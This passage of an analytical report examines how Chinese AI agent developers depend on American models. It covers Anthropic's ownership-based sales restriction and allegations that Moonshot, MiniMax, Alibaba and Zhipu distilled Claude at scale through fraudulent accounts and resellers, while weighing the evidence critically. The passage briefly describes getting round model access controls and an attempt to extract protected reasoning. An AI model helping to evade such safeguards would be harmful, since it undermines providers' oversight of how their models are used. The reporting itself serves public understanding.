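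| Qwen | no, though the first Mobile-Agent did | none known | alleged | unknown |
| Genspark | yes, mainly Claude and GPT | not in its two known adapted models | unknown | not applicable, as it rents the models directly |

"Unknown" and "none known" mean that evidence is missing, not that a company has refused to provide it. The last column is only indirect evidence of copying, because a harness can contain a separate connector for each model.

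### Running on a rented model

The Chinese developers depend less on other companies' models than most agent makers do. Staufer and colleagues found that only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers in the AI Agent Index ran their own models. Most of the other agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among model suppliers, but Breeze, an agent builder from the American software company HubSpot, supports only OpenAI's models. Because there are so few suppliers, a price rise or outage at one can affect many agents at once.

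Of the six families, only Genspark still relies on American models. Alibaba and ByteDance used them in early agents but replaced them as their own models improved.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If that is right, some people who thought they were using Kimi were using an American model, and any of them who had chosen Kimi to keep company data away from American suppliers would have sent it to one anyway. The claim rests on Anthropic's own records, and the share of Kimi's requests involved can't be calculated without its total traffic.

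### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic did not allow the use of Claude in China, but a Chinese company could still get access through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic ended that access on 4 September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the new rule excludes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions, wherever the company operates. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China.

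Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with intelligence agencies, and that the companies could use Claude to speed up their own AI development, including by distillation. The Decoder reported that the Financial Times expected the rule to affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

A Singapore start-up that sells an agent running on Claude can keep using Claude if Chinese companies own 40% of the start-up. If it sells another 15% to a Chinese company, bringing the Chinese share to 55%, it loses access, even if its staff, servers and customers stay where they are. A Singapore subsidiary fully owned by ByteDance would lose access immediately.

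The ownership threshold doesn't depend on where the founders come from. This matters for Genspark, which was still using Claude in March 2026 and appeared in Anthropic's marketing that spring, so Anthropic evidently did not consider it Chinese-owned. Manus is harder to classify because Chinese investors bought it back from Meta. The rule excludes Manus if Chinese companies now hold more than half of it, but Manus has not disclosed its shareholdings.

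The rule had little direct effect on the products of the five companies that train their own models. ByteDance's Agent TARS had stopped depending on Claude by June 2025, three months before the rule. Start-ups without their own model are more vulnerable, because they could lose a supplier if they take Chinese investment. They can fall back on open models such as Kimi and Qwen, which had become much better at agent work by 2026.

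### Weights and interfaces

None of the six families is known to have started from a Western model's weights. ByteDance built the first UI-TARS on Alibaba's Qwen and later used its own Seed model. The two models Genspark is known to have adapted are also Chinese.

Reliance on interfaces is the mildest kind. If a Chinese model accepts requests in Claude's format, a programmer whose harness uses that format can switch to the model by changing a few settings. Customers of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, have used its models through Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Anthropic.

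Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, in 2024. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied supported it. Using the protocol requires neither Anthropic's models nor its permission.

### What a developer can get from another model's outputs

Distillation is the most disputed of the four kinds. For example, a developer that wants its model to find errors in spreadsheets can give a stronger model a faulty workbook and save every step, such as opening the file, checking the formulas and correcting a total. It then trains its own model to choose the same steps, using the saved steps in place of human demonstrations.

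The stronger model can also generate practice tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the weaker model's attempts. ByteDance disclosed that it used GPT-4o as a grader for UI-TARS-2. Zhipu's researchers collected demonstrations for ComputerRL from unnamed closed models.

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not illegal, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026. The dispute is over whether a company may distill a competitor's model without permission.

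Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and job advertisements. They described researchers using American models to answer questions and write code for training, and companies building software to automate the process. This evidence is useful because it doesn't come from an American AI company. It shows that the practice is common in China, but not that any particular Kimi or Qwen model depended on it.

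### The first detailed accusation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said Moonshot collected more than 3.4 million, targeting tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and the development of computer-use agents, and MiniMax collected over 13 million, targeting coding, tool use and orchestration.

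These are the main abilities that Moonshot and MiniMax were building into their agents. A month earlier, Moonshot had released K2.5, which could operate a computer and direct a swarm of agents. But almost every developer was working on the same abilities, so the overlap is weak evidence by itself.

Anthropic gave more specific grounds for naming the companies. It said request metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it cited metadata and technical infrastructure, and said the timing fitted the company's public product plans. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic also said that other companies had seen the same actors on their services in some of the cases.

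Metadata that points to named employees would be strong evidence of who sent the requests. But Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check the match or look for other explanations.

### The accusation about Kimi K3

The US government took up the issue in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, within a week of K3's launch, he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, to develop K3. He did not publish the underlying evidence in the post, which is quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*.

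Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture and rejected the suggestion that they came from distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This is narrower than denying that it ever trained on Claude's outputs, and a model can benefit from both a better architecture and distilled data.

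China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The ministry gave no examples of American companies that had done it.

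The ministry also pointed out that Chinese models had appeared very soon after the American ones they supposedly copied. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV made the same point about K3, claiming without proof that it was already in internal evaluation by April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough to be copied. Even if that date is correct, Moonshot could have used Fable for the last stages of K3's training, or older Claude models earlier.

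Anthropic's September report, published two months later, fits the second possibility better. Anthropic wrote that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot passed to Claude went to Opus, the tier below Fable. The only attempt on Fable it described was Zhipu's, and Zhipu gave up because of the model's safeguards. The report doesn't rule out the White House's claim, since the government may have other information, but Anthropic did not publicly confirm the claim's most important detail.

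K3's behaviour also provided some evidence. After Moonshot AI launched the model, people shared a screenshot in which it called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. Training on Claude's outputs would explain this, but so might training on ordinary web pages, which contain many conversations with Claude. Greenblatt published the analysis before K3's weights were available, so he must have used a hosted service. If Moonshot really was passing some requests to Claude, a few of the answers may have come from Claude itself.

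### More accusations since the summer

Anthropic has since accused more companies and given much higher figures. In June it told two US senators that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. By September it put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. Either the traffic had grown very quickly or Anthropic had traced more of it to Alibaba.

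| Developer | Anthropic's claim in February 2026 | Anthropic's claim in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| ByteDance | not accused | not accused |

The September accusation against MiniMax is less direct. Anthropic says that MiniMax secretly owned a service that resold access to American models. Because the service offered no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's, Anthropic concludes that its purpose was to collect training data. But a reseller could have left those models out because customers can easily get them elsewhere, so the service may just have been meant to make money.

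On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, of making distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies dated Moonshot's use of Claude and GPT to mid-2025 and Alibaba's to late 2025. The agencies wrote that the distillation campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

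OpenAI later said it had stopped an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The US has threatened to act on these claims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were possible where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu that month defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. In June, US export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in Fortune.

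### How much of this should one believe?

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the accusations support the US chip export controls it favours. It wrote in February that Chinese progress shouldn't count as evidence against those controls, because much of that progress depended on American models. Anthropic also sells access to an expensive model, so it benefits if customers regard cheaper rivals as copies.

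OpenAI and Google reported activity in early 2026 similar to what Anthropic alleged, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The article argues for export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, followed by sanctions if they don't stop. OpenAI and Google share Anthropic's commercial interest, and the US agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them, so their accounts are not fully independent confirmation. Together with the Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed, they still make it likely that some large-scale distillation took place.

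It is much less clear how much the Chinese agents gained from it. The number of exchanges is a poor measure, because an exchange is one request and one reply, and an agent makes many requests during a task. If a typical task took 50 exchanges, Moonshot's 3.4 million would amount to 68,000 tasks. That is substantial, since Moonshot had K2 imitate only tens of thousands of examples of tool use. But it is an upper limit for tasks of that length, because Moonshot may have discarded most of the results or used Claude for something else.

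Ordinary programming can also produce very large counts. A thousand engineers, each sending Claude 500 coding requests a day, would reach 13 million in 26 working days. Anthropic says the suspicious traffic differed in having many near-identical prompts concentrated on a few abilities. But by its own account, some of the later traffic was not simple copying. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

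Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but the 151 million exchanges it counted took place from May to July, and Qwen3.7-Max came out in May. Most of those exchanges were therefore too late to help that model at its release. Some of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges were probably also too late for K3, which launched in mid-July. Earlier distillation could have helped both models, but these figures don't measure it.

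Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard for outsiders to measure. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without Claude's outputs. Only the developers could do this for their own models, and none of the accused companies has published such a comparison.

### Does reinforcement learning make distillation less important?

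Giulia Neaher, the Stimson Center analyst, told DW that K3 succeeded largely because of the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it. The growing role of reinforcement learning supports this view. A model that imitates Claude also learns Claude's mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning can lead a model to methods it was never shown. Moonshot attributed almost all of Kimi-Researcher's improvement on Humanity's Last Exam to this kind of training. It also requires practice environments, which a developer can't get just by saving another model's answers.

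Distillation is still useful alongside reinforcement learning, because a model that fails every attempt has no successes to learn from, and good demonstrations can get it past that point. Zhipu's phone model reached most of its final AndroidWorld score by imitating demonstrations, before reinforcement learning began. Those demonstrations didn't necessarily come from a Western model.

American models can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that some of the February campaigns sought tens of thousands of practice tasks, and that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. Distillation therefore probably matters less than it once did for an agent's best performance, and more for how quickly and cheaply a developer can reach it.

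### What happens when access gets harder

American developers' stronger defences are beginning to give some evidence of how much Chinese developers relied on these outputs. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times. If so, Zhipu was relying on American outputs for its newest flagship. However, this explanation comes from one anonymous source, and Zhipu did release GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model, that month.

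A restriction on chips may soon matter more. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation would have an effect sooner, because they slow the later training that improves an existing model. Limits on computing power mainly affect pretraining, the long first stage in which a new flagship model gets its basic abilities.

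Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents much of its computing power abroad. If it loses all of that access, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Some data-centre operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue their existing services, and the US Commerce Department will decide case by case.
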